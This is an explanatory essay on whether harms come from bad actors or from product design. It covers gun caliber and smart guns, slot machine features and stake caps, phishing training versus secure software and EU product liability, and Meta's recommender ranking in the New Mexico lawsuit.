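Opponents of gun control often say that guns don't kill people, people do. As a causal claim this treats the shooter and the gun as rivals, although a shooting needs both. It is more useful to ask whether the same attacker would have killed the victim with a different weapon. The number of deaths can be written as

deaths = number of attacks × share of attacks that kill.

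In *Is Gun Control Likely to Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), the criminologist Franklin Zimring compared how often gun and knife attacks were fatal, using about 23,000 attacks that Chicago police recorded from 1965 to 1967. About 12% of the gun attacks were fatal, compared with 2.4% of the knife attacks. Most gun killings involved a single wound, and many grew out of quarrels between people who knew each other, so Zimring doubted that the attackers had all firmly decided to kill.

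People who want to kill may be more likely to choose guns, in which case the difference in deaths reflects their intentions as well as their weapons. Zimring's next study, *The Medium Is the Message* (1972), reduced this problem by comparing guns of different calibers (roughly, bullet diameters). Attacks with .38 caliber guns were about twice as deadly as those with .22s, and it seems less likely that people who want to kill carefully choose a caliber.

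Anthony Braga and Philip Cook tested this again in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury in Criminal Assaults* (2018). They studied 511 people shot in Boston between 2010 and 2014, including nearly everyone who died and a sample of those who survived. They could establish the caliber in 367 cases. Compared with small calibers such as the .22, the odds of death were 2.25 times as high for medium calibers such as the 9 mm, and 4.54 times as high for large ones such as the .45.

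These ratios compare odds, not probabilities. If 10 of every 100 people shot with small-caliber guns died, the ratios would imply about 20 deaths per 100 for medium calibers and 34 for large ones. Braga and Cook estimated that if every attacker had used a small-caliber gun, Boston would have had 39.5% fewer gun homicides.

Attackers with larger-caliber guns did not appear to behave differently. Caliber had no systematic relationship with the number of wounds, their location on the body, or the circumstances of the attack. This is good evidence that the gun itself matters, though it can't completely rule out differences in skill or determination. The caliber was also unknown in 28% of cases, and attackers limited to smaller guns might fire more shots.

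The effect of guns on the number of attacks is more disputed. Gary Kleck and Karen McElrath, in *The Effects of Weaponry on Human Violence* (1991), found that attackers with guns were less likely to injure their victims, perhaps because a threat was often enough. They estimated that this largely offset the greater deadliness of gunshot wounds. But their data combined surveys of survivors with separate records of killings, so the two groups may not have been comparable.

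The choice of weapon also makes a large difference in suicides, which account for more than half of American gun deaths and do not involve a criminal attacking someone else. About nine in ten people who attempt suicide with a gun die, a much higher share than for most other methods.

This evidence contradicts the 2005 Act's finding that the harm is caused solely by criminals, but it doesn't prove that gun makers should be liable. A larger caliber is more likely to kill a victim, but it is also more likely to stop an attacker, so a court would have trouble calling it a defect.

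### Why personalized guns stalled

A personalized or "smart" gun fires only for authorized users, identified by a fingerprint, for example, or a radio signal from a watch. It could prevent some shootings by children, thieves and teenagers who find a parent's gun, but not shootings by owners using their own guns or shootings with the hundreds of millions of ordinary guns that Americans already have.

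In 2000 Smith & Wesson promised the Clinton administration that it would develop the technology, as part of a deal to settle some of the city lawsuits. Gun owners boycotted the company, its sales fell sharply, and its British parent sold it the next year for a fraction of what it had paid, leaving other manufacturers little reason to follow.

A 2002 New Jersey law gave gun-rights supporters a reason to stop the first personalized handgun from going on sale. It required the state's dealers to switch to selling only personalized handguns about three years after one came on the market anywhere in the country. When a Maryland dealer announced in 2014 that he would stock a German model, the Armatix iP1, he received death threats and changed his mind. In 2019, New Jersey changed the law to require only that dealers offer at least one approved model.

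Buyers also reasonably worried that the electronics would fail when they needed the gun. In 2017 a hacker showed that he could fire a locked iP1 by holding cheap magnets against it. The American company Biofire began taking orders in 2023 for a pistol that recognizes its owner's fingerprint or face, but personalized guns remain a tiny part of the market. Carmakers installed collapsible steering columns under pressure from federal standards and lawsuits. Gun makers have faced no comparable penalty for failing to develop personalized guns, and they have faced a boycott for trying to develop them.

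## Is problem gambling a fault of the gambler or of the machine?

Both the gambler and the machine contribute to problem gambling. Most people who play slot machines never lose control, so differences between people matter. But a game's design also affects how many players lose control and how much money they lose. Doctors diagnose gambling disorder when someone keeps gambling despite serious harm and has trouble stopping.

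Gambling companies can't point to misuse as gun makers do, because a man who loses his rent on a slot machine has usually broken no law and has used the machine as its maker intended, though for too long. The industry instead distinguishes between a majority who gamble responsibly and a minority who have a problem.

### The Reno model

Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer (2004), in *A science-based framework for responsible gambling*, set out principles for gambling companies, health services, consumer groups and governments. Researchers call these principles the Reno model. Hancock and Smith (2017), in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)*, list its assumptions, including these:

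- The decision to gamble belongs to the individual, who needs to know how the games work and what the consequences could be.
- Gambling may harm a small number of players. Programs should mainly target them, and should avoid spoiling other people's enjoyment.
- Companies, governments and researchers have similar goals and should work together.

On these assumptions, the obvious remedies are information for everyone and treatment for the few who have a problem. Changing every machine seems to burden the majority with a remedy they don't need. In a later paper, which Hancock and Smith say was prepared for the Australian gambling industry's main trade body, the model's creators attributed excessive gambling to "a series of poor decision-making and/or ill-informed choices".

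Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Extending the RENO Model* that responsible gambling programs copied responsible drinking programs and emerged partly to deflect government oversight. They also disclose funding from lotteries, casinos and a slot machine manufacturer. That funding is a reason to want evidence from people the industry doesn't pay, though it doesn't make the model wrong.

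In *Clarifying Responsible Gambling and its Concept of Responsibility* (2021), the model's creators, Blaszczynski, Shaffer and colleagues, reply that critics have misread them and that they never gave individuals sole responsibility. They say governments have to protect consumers, companies have to comply and help players keep within their means, and critics should pay at least as much attention to governments as to companies. This is a fair correction, but someone could accept all of it and still leave the machines unchanged, since under the model companies mainly have to inform and assist the player.

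### Schüll and the machine zone

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Heavy players told her that they played to stay in "the machine zone" rather than to win. In this state they forgot the time, their surroundings and the value of money. Designers were trying to increase "time on device". Schüll concluded that addiction develops between a person and a machine, so researchers who study only the person miss much of the cause.

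If Schüll is right, informed choice protects people less than the Reno model assumes. A gambler may know the odds and freely decide to sit down, but she makes the next thousand decisions in a state where she is barely deciding. But Schüll found many of her gamblers through support groups and clinics, so her book is better evidence about how machines keep problem gamblers playing than about how many players develop a problem.

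She and other researchers have described several features that keep people playing.

The simplest relevant feature of the machine is its speed. A lottery player may wait days for a result, while a slot player can get one every few seconds. Schüll reports that fast video poker players complete as many as 1,200 hands an hour.

Play is also continuous. Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* that the body limits how much a person can eat or drink, whereas an online gambler can go on all day and night until the money runs out.

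In a near miss, the jackpot symbol stops just above or below the winning line. A computer chip picks a number that determines the result, and designers can assign many numbers to the blanks beside the jackpot symbol and very few to the symbol itself. This makes near misses far more common than the visible reels suggest. Luke Clark and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, found that people disliked near misses more than other losses but were keener to continue after them, as long as they had picked the symbol themselves.

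Machines also present some losses as wins. Suppose a player bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines, $1 in all, and one line pays 30 cents. She has lost 70 cents, but the machine flashes and plays its winning music. Mike Dixon and colleagues measured sweating in 40 novice players and found that their bodies reacted to these losses much as they did to real wins (*Losses Disguised as Wins in Modern Multi-Line Video Slot Machines*, 2010).

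Finally, players can add money easily. Slot machines began to accept banknotes, so players no longer had to get up for coins. Wardle and colleagues describe gambling sites that make deposits easy and withdrawals difficult, and that prompt customers to deposit more as they log out.

Experiments on near misses and losses disguised as wins mostly measure what people feel over a few minutes. They show how a machine could encourage someone to continue, but not how much each feature contributes to gambling disorder.

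### What an hour of play costs

The house edge is the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average. The average loss is

expected loss per hour = stake × games per hour × house edge.

Until April 2019, touchscreen terminals in British betting shops let customers bet up to £100 on roulette every 20 seconds, or 180 times an hour. The government then cut the maximum stake to £2. In 2025 it also capped stakes on online slots, which can run no faster than one spin every 2.5 seconds. The table gives the cost of betting the maximum, assuming a house edge of 5% for the slots.

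| Game | Stake | Games per hour | House edge | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal roulette before the cap | £100 | 180 | 2.7% | £486 |
| Terminal roulette after the cap | £2 | 180 | 2.7% | £9.72 |
| Online slot, age 25 and over | £5 | 1,440 | 5% | £360 |
| The same slot at half the speed | £5 | 720 | 5% | £180 |
| Online slot, age 18 to 24 | £2 | 1,440 | 5% | £144 |

At the same £2 stake, the online slot costs about 15 times as much per hour as roulette, mostly because it is eight times as fast. Halving the speed saves as much as halving the stake. But slowing the game affects everyone who plays at full speed, not just people who would bet more than a stake cap allows.

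Gamblers can partly undo either measure by playing longer. In 2015 the British government tried a milder rule that required customers to use an account or get permission from staff before staking more than £50 on a terminal. Its evaluation the next year found that many had instead bet slightly less than £50 and played for longer. Making up the difference this way is much harder under a £2 cap, because a roulette player would need 50 hours to lose what they used to lose in one.

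### Do messages and voluntary limits work?

In 2015 a group funded by British bookmakers launched the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", at first with the word "fun" in much larger letters than the rest. Like "drink responsibly", the slogan leaves gamblers to work out when they have gone too far. Philip Newall and colleagues tested it in *Impact of the "When the Fun Stops, Stop" Gambling Message on Online Gambling Behaviour* (2022), an experiment in which people could bet real money on online roulette, and found no evidence that it reduced betting. In an earlier experiment with 506 football fans, people accepted 41.3% of the bets on offer when they saw the slogan and 37.8% when they didn't, though a difference that small may be due to chance.

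Messages that interrupt play do somewhat better than static ones. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment in which 83% of students could recall a pop-up message, while only 15.6% could recall a static one. But in another experiment in that review, messages corrected players' mistaken beliefs about the game without changing how they gambled.

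The content of the message matters too. In *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure* (McGivern, Hussain and colleagues, 2019), 45 casual gamblers played a rigged roulette game with play money. Pop-ups about the player's own spending reduced the size of bets, while generic warnings did no better than control messages. *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* cautions that much of this research consists of small laboratory studies. When a real online casino showed players a pop-up after 1,000 slot games in a row, fewer than 1% stopped.

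Many gambling sites let customers set their own limits. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (2019), Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues randomly chose which of 4,328 online gamblers would see a prompt to set a limit. The prompted gamblers were far more likely to set one, but on average they lost as much money as the others. Wardle and colleagues, summarizing earlier reviews, judge voluntary limits mostly ineffective and mandatory ones effective. Shaffer and colleagues warn that players who have to choose a limit may choose a very high one and then play up to it, which is an argument for having someone else set the maximum.

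Self-exclusion lets people ban themselves from gambling. Wardle and colleagues think it can work if operators apply it strictly. A ban from one casino does little if there is another across the street, so Britain requires every licensed online operator to use a single national register. But the register doesn't cover unlicensed sites, which remain available, and people have to recognize they have a problem before they sign up for self-exclusion.

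### Taking away the machines

Norway went furthest in restricting the supply. It banned slot machines from accepting banknotes in 2006 and removed the machines altogether in July 2007.

The banknote ban tested one design feature almost in isolation. In *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, Marianne Hansen and Ingeborg Rossow (2010) compared large school surveys from before and after the ban and found that problem gambling among teenagers fell by about a fifth. Ingeborg Lund (2009) studied adult slot players in *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers when EGMs are Banned*. She found that after the machines themselves were banned, people gambled less often and reported fewer problems, with little sign that they had moved to other games.

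Norway's removal of its gambling machines provides stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment because it involved real gamblers and their own money. It also counts against the view that people with a gambling problem will always find another way to gamble. But Norway removed the machines just as the first smartphones were appearing, and if a country did the same today, its gamblers could still use online casinos on their phones. From 2009, a Norwegian state company installed new machines that required a personal card and enforced limits on losses.

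The effects of Britain's £2 cap are harder to measure. Bookmakers' income from roulette on the terminals collapsed, and William Hill announced plans to close about 700 shops. Some customers moved to the terminals' slot-style games, which already had a £2 limit but run much faster. Less than a year after the cap took effect, the pandemic closed every betting shop, so researchers can't easily separate the cap's effect on gambling problems from everything else that changed.

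In the months after the online slot limits took effect in April and May 2025, operators still earned more from online slots than a year earlier. Most players had always bet far less than £5 a spin, so the cap did not affect them. The cap could still have reduced losses among the few who bet the most, but that would not be visible in total revenue.

Australia has not tried a low cap on bets nationally. In its report *Gambling* (2010), the Productivity Commission, the government's advisory body on economic policy, recommended a maximum bet of A$1 per button press, but the government did not adopt it. According to Wardle and colleagues, the industry claimed to have A$40 million to fight gambling machine reforms, which it called "un-Australian".

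### How small is the minority?

The industry replies that the great majority of its customers come to no harm. Surveys largely support this, usually finding gambling disorder in about 1% of adults, but many of the adults surveyed rarely or never gamble. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that about 95,000 people who played machines at least weekly were problem gamblers. They made up roughly 0.6% of all adults and 15% of weekly machine players, and accounted for around 40% of the money spent on the machines.

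Researchers estimate a share like this by asking a sample of people how much they spend on gambling and giving them a screening questionnaire, with questions such as whether they have bet more than they could afford to lose. They then add up the spending of everyone who scores above a threshold and divide it by the sample's total spending. The result is uncertain because people misremember their losses and because a typical survey includes few problem gamblers. The Commission's own estimates ranged from 22% to 60%. In *What Proportion of Ontario Gambling Revenue Is Derived from Problem Gamblers?* (2007), Robert Williams and Robert Wood used spending diaries to reduce errors of memory. They estimated that problem gamblers were 4.8% of the population and supplied about 36% of revenue.

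Company records measure spending more accurately but don't show who has a gambling disorder. Wardle and colleagues cite an American study in which 5.7% of sports bettors accounted for 80% of spending. Some of these bettors may be rich and have no gambling problem, so the 80% isn't the share of spending that comes from people with a disorder.

Wardle and colleagues also estimate that gambling disorder may affect 15.8% of adults who use online casinos or slots, compared with 8.9% of those who bet on sports. People who already have a problem may seek out faster games, so the games may not cause the whole difference. Norway's experience suggests they cause some of it.

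The industry's better argument is that gambling has benefits. The Productivity Commission estimated these at A$12.1 billion or more a year, counting tax revenue and the enjoyment of recreational gamblers, and put the cost of problem gambling at A$4.7 billion or more. This is a reason not to ban gambling, but it is a weak objection to a low stake limit, which would not affect someone who bets 50 cents at a time.

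The revenue figures also undermine the Reno model's assumption that companies and public health officials have similar goals. If a third of a company's income comes from people who can't control their gambling, a program that cured them would cost the company much of that income.

### The lawsuits against betting apps

American gamblers have begun to argue in court that betting apps are defective products. In March 2026 two men sued DraftKings, FanDuel, the National Football League and the data company Genius Sports in Philadelphia. Bloomberg Government's *NFL, DraftKings, FanDuel Sued Over Addictive Product Designs* (2026) reports that they had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), their complaint focuses on microbets (bets on small events within a game) and on the companies' use of betting histories and phone notifications to bring customers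 back.

The suit is one of three that the Public Health Advocacy Institute, a nonprofit, had recently filed in Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, according to Bloomberg Law's *DraftKings, FanDuel Cases Push Bounds of Design Defect Case Law* (2026). A later proposed class action in Massachusetts accuses DraftKings of using AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then sending them promotions (summarized in Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*). Three bettors in New Orleans have since filed another against DraftKings, FanDuel and two casinos, according to Tupikova's *FanDuel and DraftKings Sued in Louisiana Over Betting App Design* (2026).

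The companies have some legal support. Edelstein's *One Sportsbook Lawsuit Involving DraftKings Tossed, Another Gets Filed* (2026) reports that the day before the Philadelphia suit, a federal judge dismissed DraftKings from a similar case because Pennsylvania law doesn't require sportsbooks to police their customers' habits. In July both companies asked the Philadelphia judge to dismiss the new suit too, arguing that courts had already settled that they have no duty to protect customers of this kind, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *FanDuel and DraftKings seek dismissal of lawsuit* (2026). But even if a company has no duty to watch over its customers, it could still have a duty not to sell them a defective product, just as GM did not have to stop people from speeding but did have to take care with its steering columns.

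To win on design, the gamblers will probably need to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced their losses. A lawyer for the plaintiff in one of the Massachusetts cases told ESPN that the companies could install stronger safeguards but choose not to, according to Front Office Sports (2026). She compared the apps to Meta's and Google's platforms, which face similar claims about addictive design. FanDuel and DraftKings say in CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans* that they already offer tools to help addicted gamblers slow down. A court may therefore have to decide whether optional tools are an adequate substitute for safer defaults.

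## Can software be made secure by training its users?

Training makes users slightly more careful, but it does not make software secure. Most of the evidence concerns phishing messages, which trick people into revealing a password or running a malicious program. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports a large experiment in which training cut the share of hospital staff who fell for a fake email by only 1.7 percentage points. Some changes to the software itself have helped much more.

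### The careless user

In the 1990s many corporate security departments considered their colleagues the weakest link in security, careless people who picked bad passwords and stuck them to their screens. For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse asked employees why they behaved this way. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction company.

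Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and the other half left that question blank. One employee said he had to write his down because the company made him change it every month. Others got around the rule with a series such as name1, name2 and name3. The company wanted frequent changes to limit the damage from a stolen password, but the rule led people to use passwords that were easier to steal.

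The study relied on a small sample and people's own accounts of their behavior, so it is better evidence of why they broke the rules than of how often break-ins followed. Adams and Sasse also found that some users did not understand the threats. One man thought his wife's maiden name was a safe password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it, but attackers use software that tries long lists of names. They wanted companies to train users about such threats, but objected to rules that people could not follow while doing their jobs. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST came to share their view of routine password changes and advised against requiring them.

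### Who pays when software fails?

Software companies have had less reason than carmakers to worry about design defects, because their licenses usually supply the program "as is" and limit the company's liability to the price the customer paid.

Washington State's supreme court enforced such a term in 2000. A construction company had used a program whose bug made its bid $1.95 million too low. The vendor already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers, but the court held the company to the license, which limited the company's claim to the fee for the program. The same terms cover flaws that let attackers in, although this bug was not one of them.

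Vendors also leave much of the security work to customers, who have to install patches (corrections to flawed software), change factory passwords and switch off features they don't need. If an attacker uses a flaw that the vendor patched a month ago, the vendor can truthfully say that the customer failed to update. But the vendor wrote the flawed code and decided whether updates would install automatically.

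### What phishing training achieves

UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page. It had either tips or an interactive quiz, and was either generic or about that email. People in the fifth group saw only an ordinary error message. For four of the ten emails, the table gives the share of people who clicked, with a simple average for the trained groups.

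| Subject of the fake email | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten | 13.8% | 12.0% |

The subject of the email made far more difference than the training did. An attacker can choose the subject, and often needs only one person to click. If each of *n* people clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others,

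chance that someone clicks = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For an attacker who writes to 20 people, training at the average rates in the table lowers this chance from about 95% to 92%.

Ho and colleagues offer two reasons for the small effect. First, only people who click see the training, yet 56% of employees clicked at least once during the eight months, including many who had avoided several earlier emails. Second, most people who saw the training ignored it. More than half of sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive quiz were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

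*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an experiment led by Daniele Lain, followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Of the employees offered training after a click, 801 fell for two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 of those who got none. Lain and Jost later concluded in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) that the benefit comes from the periodic reminder that phishing exists, because employees rarely read the lesson.

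Other researchers have found larger benefits. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists many favorable results, including a 2009 study of 515 people who still remembered their training two weeks later. Siadati and colleagues, whose work Ho and colleagues describe, analyzed eight months of training at a company with 19,000 employees and concluded that it helped people recognize persuasive attacks. But they had no randomized control group, so they estimated the effect with a statistical model. Many of the other favorable results come from laboratory studies, including one in which volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. The workplace experiments are better evidence of what an employer can expect.

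It is also hard to deter someone from being fooled. A man who drives home drunk usually knows that he is breaking the law, while a nurse who opens a fake vacation policy thinks she is doing her job. Employees can still help by reporting suspicious emails. Lain's first experiment found that when staff had a button for this, the company could spot new attacks quickly, and this works even if most people never press the button.

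### Changes to the software

Three design remedies have measured results, and none of them needs the user to recognize a fake.

A macro is a small program inside a document. Criminals used to email fake invoices containing malicious macros, and Microsoft Office displayed a warning with a button that let the recipient run them anyway. In 2022 Microsoft removed that button for files from the internet, so running the macro now takes several steps. The security company Proofpoint counted 66% fewer attack campaigns using macros in June 2022 than in October 2021. Microsoft had announced the change in advance, and some attackers switched methods before it reached most users. Many attackers moved to other file types, such as disk images and shortcuts, and campaigns using those rose by nearly 175%.

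Phishing-resistant login replaces the typed password or code with a secret key stored on a phone or a small USB device. The device uses a separate key for each web address, so even a convincing fake site at a slightly different address gets nothing that works on the real one. Google began requiring such devices for its staff in early 2017, and said in July 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. Google had no control group, but the way the device works makes the result believable. The device doesn't stop an employee from installing malicious software.

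Memory-safe languages prevent a common kind of programming mistake. A program written in C or C++ can read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch, and attackers use such errors to take control. Rust and similar languages block most of them. From 2019 Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in these languages, and the share of Android's security flaws that came from memory errors fell from 76% that year to 24% in 2024. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. Most undiscovered flaws are in new code, because engineers have had less time to find them there.

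### Secure by design in the United States

In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began asking software companies to take over more of the work of keeping software secure. The campaign was part of a White House effort to move responsibility from users to manufacturers, according to GovCIO Media's *How CISA's 'Secure by Design' Guides Cybersecurity in Software Development*. CISA compared the campaign with car safety in the 1960s.

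Secure by design means that a company removes as many exploitable flaws as it can before selling a product. Secure by default means that the product is safe to use out of the box. CISA's *Secure by Design* adds that customers should not have to pay extra for features such as multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password. A product can meet only one of these standards. For example, a carefully written database that accepts connections from anyone until its owner sets a password is secure by design but not by default.

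Security Magazine's *CISA announces Secure by Design pledges from leading tech providers* reports that 68 companies signed a pledge in May 2024 with seven goals, including fewer default passwords and a measurable reduction in at least one type of flaw. But CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is "voluntary and not legally binding". A company that makes no measurable progress within a year is only encouraged to tell CISA what went wrong.

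The program lost momentum in 2025. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had helped lead it, left in April, and CISA lost about a third of its staff that year. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped a government-wide requirement that vendors vouch for their secure development practices before selling software to federal agencies, leaving each agency to decide what to ask for. The pledge still exists and had 367 signers by June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), but that count doesn't measure how much safer the signers' products became.

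### Binding rules in Europe

The European Union has made similar principles compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network, and it imposes these duties on manufacturers, among others:

- They have to assess a product's security risks in its intended and reasonably foreseeable use, and design it accordingly.
- They must sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, according to the requirements reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025).
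- They have to fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter.
- When they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, they have to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets the periods for support and reporting. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Most of its other duties start on December 11, 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

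Regulators enforce the Act, while the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people sue if they are injured by products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. The directive defines software as a product, and its preamble, in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, includes AI systems and software that people use online. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. If they show that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes a defect unless the maker rebuts this. The maker can't use a license to escape liability.

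Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a new home storage device and wipes a family's photographs. The directive covers destroyed personal data, so the family can sue, although the compensation may be small. If they ignored an update that would have fixed the flaw, a court can reduce or refuse the award. If the attacker had instead copied the photographs and posted them online, the directive would not cover the leak itself, because it compensates for lost data, not exposure. If the attacker wiped an accountant's client files, the accountant would also get nothing, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The directive would not have helped the construction company in Washington either, since it compensates only individuals.

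### Attackers, small firms and volunteers

The attacker commits the crime and deserves the blame for it, as vendors can point out, but the vendor may also owe the victim something. The directive's preamble, in the text from the Council of the European Union, keeps the maker of a defective product fully liable when a third party exploits a vulnerability in it. The American gun law, by contrast, treats the shooter's crime as the only proximate cause.

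A better objection is that attackers adapt, as they did when Microsoft blocked macros. No company can write flawless software, so strict liability might make companies pay for every ingenious attack. The directive limits this risk. A vulnerability counts as a defect only if it makes the product less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It is hard to predict how much safety courts will think people are entitled to expect from software.

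The rules could also burden small firms. Risk assessments, documentation and five years of patches would take a far larger share of a three-person company's income than of Microsoft's. Many firms are also unprepared. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act. Lawmakers exempted small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. They also allowed a small supplier and a larger manufacturer to agree that the manufacturer will not seek to recover compensation from the supplier, though the supplier remains liable to the injured person.

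Volunteers write much of the world's open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. Both laws exempt this software unless someone supplies it commercially. A company that builds a volunteer's code into a product it sells has to check the code and is responsible for any defect, which seems fair because the company earns the money. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a developer who gives the code away but sells support. Under the Act, charging more for support than it costs can count as commercial activity.

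### Which costs are worth paying?

The evidence does not support spending much more of employees' time on standard training. The annual course at UC San Diego Health had no detectable effect on whether staff clicked on phishing links, and if it took half an hour, they would spend about 9,900 hours a year on it. Occasional reminders and a button for reporting suspicious emails take less time and are better supported by evidence.

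The case is stronger for spending on safe defaults, phishing-resistant login and memory-safe languages for new code. These also cost money, since employees lose their login devices and programmers have to learn Rust. But Google reports that its engineers had to undo Rust changes to Android about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes, which offsets some of the expense. The results do not justify rewriting all existing software at once, because Android improved without it.

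It is still uncertain whether the new European duties are worth their cost. In 2022 the European Commission forecast that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act would cost up to about €29 billion, and that the act would reduce companies' losses from security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The forecast depends on guesses about how many attacks the rules will prevent. Microsoft's and Google's results show that better design works, but both companies made their changes without a legal duty, so the results don't show that regulation will get other companies to do the same.

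## Are social media harms caused by bad actors or by platform design?

Bad actors and platform design both cause harm, and how much each contributes depends on the harm. A man who extorts a teenager on Instagram is to blame for his crime, although Instagram may have suggested her account to him. There may be no bad actor when a teenager can't stop scrolling at two in the morning.

### "Bad actors"

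On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children. Meta's lawyers had acknowledged at trial that some bad material gets past its safeguards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After the verdict, Meta said it was clear about the challenges of "identifying and removing bad actors or harmful content" (Fortune, 2026). In August, a judge in the same case ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, and Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026) quotes a nearly identical statement.

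If harm comes from people who abuse an otherwise sound service, the remedy is to remove their accounts and posts. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026) writes that Meta's executives tend to answer criticism by pointing to the accounts they have removed. Lubin testified for the state, so he is not neutral, but he quotes a 2020 internal email which suggests that Meta was not always strict even with bad actors. Its "permanent" block on an offender's device lasted one year for sextortion (threatening to publish a victim's nude images).

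Companies also point to the choices of ordinary users. In a 2021 essay, *You and the Algorithm*, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, argued that what people see depends heavily on their own choices. A lawyer for Google, which owns YouTube, told a Los Angeles jury in 2026 that users ultimately control how devices are used, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026).

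Removing offenders is plainly right in cases of sextortion, but it does not address how they find their victims. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites a June 2019 Meta document reporting that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In New Mexico in 2024, teenagers made up about 16% of Instagram's monthly users aged 13 and over. The figures come from different years and places, so the comparison is loose, but Instagram's recommendations were at least not steering groomers away from teenagers. In a 2020 chat, a Meta employee attributed 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules to People You May Know, a feature that suggests contacts. The quoted message doesn't show how that figure was calculated.

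A child psychiatrist testified that predators also use WhatsApp. But WhatsApp does not recommend people or posts, and the judge found that it did not contribute to the harm he was trying to stop.

### How a recommender system ranks posts

A recommender system chooses and orders what a platform shows each user. Designs differ, but a typical one works in four steps.

1. It collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
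2. From records of past behavior, it predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it or commenting on it.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It shows the posts with the highest scores first.

With only two kinds of reaction,

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment).

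Suppose a user has two posts waiting: a photograph of her cousin's garden and a furious argument about the local school.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts as 15 likes | Score if a comment counts as 2 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 20% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Argument | 5% | 6% | 0.95 | 0.17 |

Giving comments more weight can move an argument above a post about a garden in a user's feed, even if neither she nor the people who wrote the posts have done anything differently. Users supply the posts and the behavior used to make the predictions, but ranking is the platform's act because only the company decides which reactions to predict and how much each one counts.

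The weight Facebook gives to reactions has affected how much harmful content its users see. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had begun in 2017 to count an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts. In 2020 Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero, and its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence.

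How a platform ranks content also influences what people post. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that a Polish political party had told Facebook that a change to its ranking had led the party to make about 80% of its posts negative, up from half.

Social media companies could aim for something other than engagement, the industry's term for clicks, comments and time spent. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for New Mexico, said Meta could give safety more weight, ask users more often what they value, and measure benefits over longer periods. An internal Meta presentation from 2023 described the ranking of teenagers' feeds as "especially driven by engagement terms".

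### What happens when someone changes the feed?

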